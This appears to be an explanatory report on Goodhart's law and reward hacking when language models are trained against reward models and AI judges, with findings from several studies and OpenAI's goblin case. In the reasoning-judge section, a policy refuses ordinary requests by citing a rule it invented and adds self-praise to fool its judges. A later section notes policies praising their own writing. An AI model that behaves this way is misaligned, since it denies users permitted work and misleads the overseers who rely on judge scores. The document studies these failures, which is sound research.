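In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy worked. If answers in the labelled data run from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones are usually better, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy that then writes 2,000 words is far outside the range where the data supported that. Gao and colleagues have seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would prefer short ones. They think extremal Goodhart explains most of the decline in their gold scores, although they didn't test this separately.

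Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Writers who have organised their thoughts may use more headings, so headings can predict a clear answer, but adding them to a muddled answer doesn't make it clear. A policy that learns to add headings raises its score without making its answers clearer, even if it never uses more headings than the best answers in the data.

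In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the measure. A policy might learn to end its answers by claiming to have covered every point, because the AI rater takes the claim as evidence that it has. This could look like an ordinary verbal habit, so a reader could not tell from the wording alone whether the policy had found a weakness in the rater or had only been reinforced for a phrase that often appeared in winning answers. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiment were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

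The cheerful line fits more than one of these. It is a causal case if it raises the score without improving the answer. It becomes an extremal case once it appears so often that readers start to mind, because the raters labeled answers when only one in twenty contained it.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe whatever path training takes. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Otherwise, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

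Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is safe if the robot follows fixed plans, because a plan that scores higher on it gains at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and can lose at most 1 by skipping the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

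The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on half the days and does nothing else has a higher proxy score than one that always cleans only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but it is worth less to the owner (0.5 against 1). Language models also act at random, and much of their style consists of frequencies, such as how often an answer has a heading or opens with praise, so there are infinitely many policies between never using a phrase and always using it.

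Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. On any set of policies that includes every small variation around some policy, a proxy that is not hackable must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless either reward gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if training only considers policies close to the best proxy score, or policies that are nearly deterministic. It assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A language model with a maximum answer length meets these conditions if the state includes all the text so far.

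Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. If a developer chooses among twenty saved versions of a model, there is normally some proxy that differs from the true reward but never ranks two versions in the opposite order. The theorem does not provide a way to find that proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem fails in a case Skalse and colleagues missed, when the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line.

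That exception describes a simple case of stylistic drift. Suppose the twenty versions differ only in how often they add a cheerful line, and that an answer's value does not depend on the other answers. Any reward that distinguishes the versions must then rank them from least to most cheerful or the reverse. If the rater favours the line even slightly and readers dislike it even slightly, the rater's ranking is the exact opposite of the readers'.

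A proxy counts as hackable, however, even if the only reversal is tiny and between two policies that training might never reach. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, in which hacking occurs only if the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. By that definition, a model that has become much more accurate and slightly more irritating has not hacked its reward. Stylistic drift may often be a flaw in a model that has improved overall.

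### How bad can the errors get?

Skalse and colleagues show that harm is possible but don't say how much. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as an answer's true value plus an error, and find that whether a KL penalty limits the harm depends on how common very large errors are.

An error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose that one answer in a billion contains a glitch that earns a reward of 10,000. If the policy instead produces the glitch in one answer in a thousand, the average reward goes up by 10 and the KL divergence by about 0.013. The other 999 answers needn't change. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed proxy reward, there are always policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy does no better than the starting model, a failure they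 call catastrophic Goodhart.

If the rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10,000 would be so improbable that the same trick would require a divergence of about 50,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing the penalty towards zero in this light-tailed case raises the true value without limit, provided that the error is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit.

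They then examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring nonsense also suggested light tails. A model that gave the best string from this search in 1% of its answers would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the two reward models are small by current standards.

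It is less plausible that errors are independent of quality than that they are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, which should not happen if both assumptions hold, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence explains the difference. In their example, a rater scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but is erratic about ordinary ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. The very highest scores then go mostly to ordinary answers that the rater happened to overrate, so selecting more strongly for high scores brings average quality back down to ordinary.

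El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error distribution determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach without assuming independence.

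An AI judge's mark out of 10 is a bounded reward, which rules out the catastrophic case. The bound gives little protection from stylistic drift, because the cheerful line needs a reward gap of only 0.20. The errors that produce a verbal habit can be small, frequent and consistent. Theorems about extreme errors apply better to a policy that finds a bizarre string with an enormous score than to one that gradually becomes chirpy.

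### Repetition across answers

The examples so far have treated a cheerful line as equally good or bad each time it appears, but readers may tire of it. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, argue that pairwise labels miss this effect of repetition. They study the phrase "rather than" in research papers and conjecture that its spread is a side effect of preference training. A rater comparing two responses can reward a phrase that sounds careful, but readers tire of it only when it recurs throughout a text or a literature.

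The training objective averages the reward over answers and scores each one separately. If a cheerful line adds 0.20 to the reward for one answer, it adds 0.20 for every answer, so the average reward rises linearly with the line's frequency. Suppose, for illustration, that readers' satisfaction is instead 0.2f − f², where f is the share of answers with the line. Satisfaction then peaks at a share of 10% and falls to zero at 20%. Training at β = 0.1 takes the share to 28%, where the line does more harm than good, even though the labels correctly recorded that it was slightly welcome when it was rare.

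The KL penalty does depend on frequency, and it stops the policy at 28% instead of 100%. But it measures distance from the starting model, which has no particular connection to how much repetition a reader will tolerate.

Disagreement between readers makes the harm still harder to see. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, two experienced researchers agreed only a little better than chance on which uses of the phrase were annoying. Such reactions would look like noise in single comparisons, but they accumulate over a long text. If each use has a chance p of annoying a given reader, the chance that at least one of k uses does so is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10%, this chance is 57% for eight uses and 88% for twenty. The formula assumes that each use annoys independently of the others, so it leaves out any irritation that grows with exposure.

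Pairwise labels can detect some repetition. A rater can mark down a long answer for repeating a phrase ten times. Human labellers also remember earlier answers. Someone who has read two hundred answers from the same model that day may be tired of its closing lines, and their labels will then partly reflect that. An AI rater that gets each pair in a fresh prompt has no such memory. This could make drift worse under AI feedback, but nobody has established that human labellers' fatigue is strong enough to matter. One of Zamaraeva and colleagues' annotators felt more annoyed as the work went on, but the share of uses they labelled annoying stayed flat.

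The conjecture about training also remains unproven. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that open reward models favour the phrase, but one open model they examined did not use it more often after preference training than before.

### Could raters judge whole sets?

If the problem is that raters judge answers one pair at a time, a developer could ask them to judge more at once. Raters who labeled whole conversations would notice a closing line that appears in all ten turns. They would still miss a line that appears once in every conversation, which is what a daily user encounters. To catch that, they would need to compare two sets of answers, each covering a range of prompts, and say which set they would rather have from one assistant.

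No one seems to have published a test of whether such labels work. Zamaraeva and colleagues call for judgements of whole papers, but for now they have only judgements of single uses, each shown with the sentences around it. A first experiment would require no model training. A researcher could take twenty good answers and make versions of the set in which 0, 1, 5 or 15 of them end with a cheerful line. Raters would then choose between the versions.

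Pairwise labels imply a prediction for this experiment. If each line adds 0.20 to the reward regardless of what the other answers contain, a set with 5 lines should beat a set with none 73% of the time, and a set with 15 should beat it 95% of the time. If people's preference instead rises with the number of lines and then reverses, the sets contain information that the pairs lack. Giving the same sets to AI raters would show whether they share people's dislike of repetition. AI raters might count the lines correctly and still prefer the set with 15.

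Even if set labels work, each one will take about twenty times as much reading, because a rater has to read forty answers instead of two. The label also doesn't show which answer or feature led the rater to choose it. A developer could estimate each answer's contribution by removing it and scoring the set again, but this would require a reliable set-level reward model and many more evaluations. It would make sense to use a small number of set labels to check a policy before using them to train one.

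### No agreed gold standard

People often don't share a goal for style, whereas they agree about the goal in many well-known cases of proxy failure. For example, Skalse and colleagues mention a racing game in which a boat spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course, and nobody watching thought this was a good way to race.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and asked how one would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke (quoted in Willison, 2024). Lambert's RLHF Book describes preference training as largely about style and subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences.

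More labels would not necessarily resolve disagreement between readers, because some of it reflects stable differences in taste that averaging will not remove. When Zamaraeva and colleagues secretly repeated some items, their two main annotators gave the same label as before about 80% of the time, but they agreed much less with each other about which uses were annoying.

A bias in the labels can become a strong habit even when it accurately reflects what readers prefer. Suppose the labels in the cheerful-line example are correct, and 55% of readers really do prefer the line while 45% would rather not have it. A reward model that learns this perfectly has the same reward gap of 0.20, and training at β = 0.05 puts the line in 74% of everyone's answers, including those given to readers who dislike it.

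The point at which such training goes too far also depends on the readers. On the invented satisfaction curve, readers are happiest when 10% of answers have a cheerful line. More tolerant readers, whose satisfaction is 0.2f − 0.2f² when a share f of answers have one, are happiest at 50%. A policy that puts a cheerful line in 28% of answers has too many for the first group and too few for the second.

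## What happens to writing trained against an AI judge?

Writing trained against an AI judge drifts towards whatever the judge rewards. In controlled experiments, policies have learned to add bold text, lists and more detail, but in one case the policy learned to cut essays to a quarter of the requested length. One policy learned to refuse ordinary requests because AI judges gave the refusals high marks. Most of these experiments also relied on an AI model for the final assessment, so they are better evidence of the drift than of what readers think of it.

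### Early cases

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI, where researcher Paul Christiano's team accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Whatever story the model had to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party. The transitions were mostly smooth, but at least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Janus (2022) published Christiano's account in *Mysteries of mode collapse*.

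*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports Christiano's explanation that a weak predictor of sentiment would be more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding would be the highest-scoring continuation of any story. The anecdote is second-hand and includes no numbers, and the team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. It is also weak evidence about AI feedback, because Dharna and colleagues describe the reward model as trained on human rankings.

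Janus also describes a summarising model that OpenAI overoptimised against a reward model trained on human feedback. Its summaries followed one template and included odd spellings such as "postponees". Labellers are unlikely to have rewarded misspellings on purpose, so the misspellings probably came from an error in the reward model.

The same post shows how easy it is to blame the wrong stage of training for a habit seen in a finished model. Its title and text originally attributed the stock answers of another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, to RLHF. The author later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF.

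The earliest case with an AI rater is probably in *Constitutional AI*, where overtrained assistants gave hostile users stock reassurance. Bai and colleagues observed the habit and gave examples, but did not measure how readers reacted to it. Like the weddings, the reassurance fits almost any prompt, so a policy can add it everywhere without adapting to what a particular prompt needs.

### Better liked, but less often satisfactory

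In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on AI feedback and had people assess it blind. The policy was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which they had first trained on Chinese and English text and on answers from GPT models. The AI rater, GPT-3.5, compared nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts, pair by pair and in both orders, and wrote out its reasoning before scoring. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, under a KL penalty.

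About 20 outside annotators then compared answers to 240 new Chinese prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They picked the answer they preferred from each pair and separately judged whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

| Stage of training | Satisfactory answers | Preference for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 62.9% | – |
| Early | 62.5% | 51.5% |
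| Middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Late | 54.6% | 54.4% |

The share of satisfactory answers fell at every stage, while preference first rose and then fell. These human judgements form a rough overoptimisation curve, although it has only a few points. By the middle of training there were 11 fewer satisfactory answers out of 240, which could be chance. By the late stage there were 20 fewer, and the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code had dropped from 47 to 39 after 360 steps, so the decline was probably real.

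Li and colleagues reviewed the answers and found that most of the wins came from style. The policy had made already satisfactory answers longer and more detailed, but the added detail also introduced more false statements and faulty reasoning. In one example, the trained policy's answer lost its satisfactory mark because it described a poem inaccurately.

Training did not discourage these errors because the rater, GPT-3.5, often mislabeled pairs. Its labels matched human judgments on 78% of pairs for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance. It tended to score detailed and attractive answers higher whether or not they were correct.

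Li and colleagues then repeated the training with better labels. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they used reference answers to separate right answers from wrong ones before the AI rater compared the reasoning. They also added some harmful prompts with safe replies. People preferred this second model to the starting model 56.9% of the time, almost as often as they had preferred the first, and found 65% of its answers satisfactory. The loss of accuracy therefore came largely from the wrong labels, while the style people liked didn't depend on them.

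These results don't support the claim that people dislike the style itself. On open questions, annotators preferred the trained model's answers 85% of the time and found as many of them satisfactory as before. But their instructions asked them to consider detail and structure, which may have favoured the longer answers. They also judged one pair at a time, so the results wouldn't show any irritation at repetition across answers.

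### How much biased data does it take?

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that a few hundred one-sided pairs can be enough to bias a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4, and removed every pair that contained the feature they were testing, either bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which the answer with the feature always won, and trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the mixture. They tested each reward model on 200 minimal pairs.

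| Biased pairs added | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removals, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. But the labels on these pairs all agreed, and no other pair contained the feature, so nothing contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, by contrast, answers with lists are common and often lose. The experiment shows that a rare feature needs very few consistent labels to become part of the reward, but not that 500 bad labels would have the same effect on a feature that is already common.

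Zhang and colleagues next used four reward models to train policies. For each of about 59,000 prompts, they sampled five answers from an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then trained that model with DPO on the answers each reward model ranked best and worst. The starting model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and all four trained versions used more. The reward model with extra bold examples produced a stronger shift towards bold.

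Training against even the reward model with no added bias made both features more common, although it had scored the version with a list higher in only 51% of minimal pairs. Perhaps answers with lists also tended to be better in other ways that this reward model scored highly. Whatever the reason, a reward model that is nearly neutral on minimal pairs can still change how often the policy uses lists.

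The training method also affected how much formatting increased. Starting from a model that used less formatting, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of answers, with PPO and with iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers after each round and the reward model labels them. Iterative DPO reached about the same level of formatting after 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO did after 60,000, and its formatting kept increasing. PPO also increased formatting more than ordinary DPO did. When the policy keeps supplying new answers, the reward model can favor the more heavily formatted ones again in every round. Cheap AI labels make this kind of training easier to run, so they could increase drift even if they were no more biased than human labels.

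The final assessment counted answers with bold text or lists but did not measure whether readers minded the formatting. The injected bias was artificial, but some AI raters have biases just as strong. On the same kind of minimal pairs, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 87% of the time.

### Does it help if the judge reasons first?

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before giving a score is harder to exploit, using a design like Gao and colleagues'. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. The others first wrote out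 their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's.

Each judge's score then served as the reward for training three policies with GRPO: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, by default with no KL penalty. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended up exploiting it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, which matches what Gao and colleagues found for larger reward models. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

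Policies trained against the reasoning judges scored much better with gpt-oss-120b. Their scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Those scores alone would suggest that the reasoning judges were a clear success.

But Liu and colleagues also read roughly 100 answers from the Llama policy and found the same trick throughout. The policy declined ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about habits that lead to success, citing a rule it had invented. It also added text claiming that its own answer was good. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

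The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge used for the second version of Arena-Hard. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on that benchmark's creative writing prompts, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on its hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again with answers designed to mislead the judge. The policies trained from Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

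This goes well beyond stylistic drift, such as adding too many headings, because the policy refused to write the essay it was asked for. It is an example of the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to show. Here a model with 8 billion parameters exploited judges many times its size. A refusal is clearly worse than the requested essay, even without a panel of readers to confirm it, but a larger sample would show how often the policy did anything else.

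Testing the judges in advance would not have predicted the outcome. Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
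| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Failed to reach high levels |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that the policies exploited in the obvious way, even though gpt-oss-120b had written its rubrics. Agreement on ordinary answers is a poor guide to agreement on the unusual answers that a policy finds after a thousand steps. Judges that learned from longer reasoning also led to better results by gpt-oss-120b's measure. Those averaging 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) did better than those averaging 43, and those averaging nearly 1,000 did best.

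One explanation is that judges trained to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, also acquired its weaknesses, so tricks that worked on them also worked on gpt-oss-120b. The other judges had different weaknesses, and tricks that worked on them did not work on the gold standard. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results for the judges that learned to reason without imitation. If it is correct, a better imitation of the gold standard can hide exploitation from the person running the experiment.

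### A judge that preferred short answers

Training on AI labels can also make writing plainer. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to remove the "AI flavor" that Chinese readers recognise in AI writing. Its signs include formal connectives, repetition, blank lines between paragraphs and stock frames such as "not only… but even more". That frame appeared 3.24 times per 1,000 words in a sample of 24 model outputs, compared with 0.12 times in 86 student essays.

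The policy was a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the judge was GLM-5.3-Flash. Qian first gave the judge 16 pairs with known answers, and it got all of them right. In a pilot with similar tests, an AI judge told human writing from machine writing at least 92% of the time, while a human rater did so 75% of the time. A judge that passes such a test can recognise AI writing, but its preferences may not match those of readers.

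Each of 32 prompts asked for a short essay of about 300 characters. Qian sampled eight essays per prompt and had the judge compare pairs of them in both orders. The judge chose the same winner both times in 307 of 382 pairs. The 240 such pairs from 24 of the prompts were available for DPO training, and Qian held back the 67 from the other eight.

| Run | Training pairs | Method | Median characters | Result |
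|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 237 | – |
| 1 | 89 | DPO | 151 | Win rate 0.833 |
| 2 | 240 | DPO | 75 | Rejected as too short |
| 3 | 90, of similar length | DPO | 121 | Rejected as too short |
| 4 | 240 | DPO with supervised term, weight 0.3 | 173 | Rejected because the style gains were lost |
| 5 | 240 | DPO with supervised term, weight 0.1 | 156 | Win rate 0.771 |

In the first run, the trained policy beat the starting one in 18 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4. A measure of repetition fell from 0.114 to zero. The essays became more like speech and were already about a third shorter than before.

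The second run used more pairs, and the essays collapsed to a median of 75 characters. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the labelled pairs, odds of about 2.1 to 1. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, the β of 0.1 used in these runs would multiply the odds of a short answer over a long one by nearly 1,900. Real training stops before that point, and answers aren't simply short or long, but the calculation shows how strongly such labels favour short answers. The second run also trained for 480 steps instead of 300, so the extra pairs may not have been the only cause.

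Qian rejected this run on a length check set in advance, and nobody compared its essays with the originals. The pairs the judge had labelled for training never differed by more than 100 characters, so it might also have marked down an essay that stopped after a quarter of the requested length. In that case, the policy would have shortened its essays more than the judge's ratings favored.

Balancing the lengths did not solve the problem. Making winners and losers equally long on average across the dataset had no effect, because DPO learns from the difference within each pair. The third run used only pairs within 30 characters of each other, and the essays still became shorter. Colloquial writing tends to be brief, so a preference for colloquial essays was also partly a preference for shorter ones. Even in these pairs, the judge picked the shorter essay 62% of the time.

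Adding a supervised term to the training objective fixed the problem. DPO on its own only raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and both can fall as the policy moves to answers unlike either. The extra term rewards the policy for giving a high probability to the winning essay itself, which keeps its essays closer to the winners in length and wording. With a weight of 0.3, the term lengthened the essays but removed the gains in spoken style. With a weight of 0.1, the policy kept the spoken style and the stock frames disappeared.

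Qian reports two sets of figures that differ on how much this restored the essays' length. The text gives medians of 170, 246 and 213 characters for the last three runs, but a table that uses the same settings for all the runs gives 121, 173 and 156. By the table, the repaired policy's essays are still a third shorter than the starting model's and only five characters longer than those from the first run. The supervised term prevented the collapse that the larger dataset had caused, but did not reverse most of the earlier shortening.

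The win rates are weak evidence of quality. One researcher tested one small model on one kind of essay, with 24 comparisons from only eight prompts. The same judge model supplied the training labels and the final evaluations, so a high win rate mainly shows that the policy had learned this judge's preferences, which included some preference for shorter essays. On the roughly 16 pairs with lengths within 100 characters of each other, the win rate was about 0.77 for the first run and 0.69 for the last. When the judge compared the two trained policies directly, it did not clearly prefer either.

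The collapse in length is much better established, because counting characters is enough to verify it. It also runs opposite to the drift people usually associate with AI feedback. The raters that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to choose longer answers, and a policy trained on their labels would probably have grown wordier. This judge favored shorter, less repetitive answers, and its policy changed accordingly. Training against an AI rater can make writing less like typical AI prose if the rater favors such writing.

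### Creative writing and human readers

Longer answers do appear in experiments on fiction and other creative writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by GRPO against a reward model that gave each text a single score. Its answers were on average 50% longer than those of a model trained only on example texts, and it added more than three times as much unnecessary explanation justifying or praising its own work. Training with a reward model that compared texts kept answers close to the original length and cut these explanations to less than half.

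This self-praise looks like a mild form of what Liu and colleagues saw. A note at the end of a story explaining how well it conveys loneliness may raise the story's score a little, but it leaves the story intact. Stronger pressure might train a policy to develop the note more than the story. The figures measure length on an internal test set, so they don't show how much readers minded.

Other researchers report success with AI judges. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used a judge that passed or failed each text, and refined the judge's evaluation instructions through a contest between a generator and a detector. The trained models reached "excellence rates" between 92% and 97% on three measures, and generally did better than models trained against an ordinary reward model. The writing may well have improved, but human readers need to confirm this, because the Llama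 policy that refused its tasks also scored about 90% on a creative writing benchmark.

A common check for exploitation is to track a second score that the policy was not trained on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies this check to creative writing and treats a rising reward with a falling benchmark score as the sign of reward hacking. This can catch an exploit that works only on the reward model, but it would miss one that also works on the benchmark, as happened with gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

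*RLMR* (2025) trained models for creative writing with two kinds of reward. One was a score from a reward model for writing quality, and the other combined that score with checks on whether the text followed the prompt's instructions. In human ratings of 200 outputs, training on the writing score alone gave fewer satisfactory results than the combined reward, both in following instructions and in the quality of the content. This suggests that a score for good writing can favour texts that read well but ignore part of the request. The ratings only compare the two rewards, so they don't show whether people liked the writing less than they had before training.

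Small tests with readers often can't settle that question. By the usual formula, detecting a true preference of 60% takes about 200 comparisons with a clear winner, and Qian puts the number at 300. Qian's own tests with a human rater had 24 and 16 comparisons, enough to detect only preferences of 85% or more. In the 16-pair test, scores had risen on a reward based on the rhythm of speech, but the rater chose the higher-scoring text in 8 pairs and the AI judge chose it in 9. With so few pairs, a modest improvement or decline could have gone unnoticed.

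## Where did deployed chatbots get their verbal habits?

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward used in training. The evidence about where other habits came from is less direct. Recent commercial models use "rather than" far more often than people did in 2019. Human raters and reward models both tend to favour the phrase, but nobody outside the companies can see how those models came to use it so much.

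*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly connected to what the text needs at that point. Because people use the same expressions, researchers can identify a tic only by comparing how often it appears in a model's output and in human writing of the same kind. Finding the cause is harder. The most convincing test would be to train the same model with and without a suspected reward, but no developer appears to have published such a test for a released chatbot.

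### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not yet seem alarming.

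Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which was set through a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation). The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality were to be a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which made the word about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

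This concentration alone doesn't show that training is responsible, because a model might mention goblins just because its instructions call for playfulness. To examine the rewards, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

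OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in reward. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21), and a reward unaffected by goblins would produce a result that lopsided only about 1% of the time. But the audit compared whole outputs rather than minimal pairs, so the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. Training would have made goblins more common whether the reward favored the goblins themselves or the playfulness that came with them.

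OpenAI also doesn't say what produced the reward. It could have been an AI judge given a description of the personality, or a reward model trained on labels from people, AI raters or both. The case is therefore evidence that a reward can spread a verbal habit, but not that an AI rater was responsible.

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1 in 50 answers to 1 in 10 under Nerdy, they might have risen from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 800 elsewhere. Both would be fivefold increases, but most mentions would still appear under Nerdy, as they did in ChatGPT.

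OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a model can learn the word from text that an earlier version wrote. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

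OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered such words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

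The evidence that the reward contributed is strong but circumstantial. The reward favoured the words, and they became more common during the training that used it. OpenAI's fixes don't test this further, because the company made several changes at once and published no figures for a model trained without the reward. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 in mid-March, but that followed the removal of the Nerdy prompt, so it isn't evidence about the reward's effect. The reward may also have strengthened an existing habit, since Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which would mean they appeared well before GPT-5.1.

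Evidence on whether people disliked the goblins is anecdotal. Some users complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation", while OpenAI staff found the early examples funny. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and that the habit became hard to miss only as it grew across model generations. This fits the earlier argument that readers can enjoy an expression at first and tire of it when it is repeated.

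### Can a habit spread beyond the prompt that taught it?

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, a habit of mentioning goblins by fine-tuning them on answers that always did so. Every training example began with the same system prompt, and they then tested the models under other prompts.

When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Llama mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under the training prompt and in 51% under the others. For Qwen, the rates were 56% and 39%. More distinctive training prompts kept the habit more confined. When the training prompt described a "Playful Mentor", a character that sounds much like Nerdy, the rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others.

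Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how close a prompt is to the model's default persona, the assistant it plays when it has no special instructions. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activations with and without the prompt. Across 15 training prompts and four habits, a habit spread further when the prompt was closer to the default. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and the habit's confinement was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

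The Playful Mentor result does not necessarily conflict with the spread of goblins from Nerdy, because Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points, while OpenAI measured proportional growth. A rise from 1 in 4,000 answers to 1 in 800 would not show up in Zhao and colleagues' results, but users of a service as large as ChatGPT would still see many goblins.

A model's earlier training also affected how far a new habit spread. In one test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, then trained it to praise users' solutions under a distinctive prompt. The gap between that prompt and the others was 7 points, compared with 21 points for a model without the goblin training. If commercial models behave the same way, a habit that stayed within one personality in one generation could spread more easily in the next.

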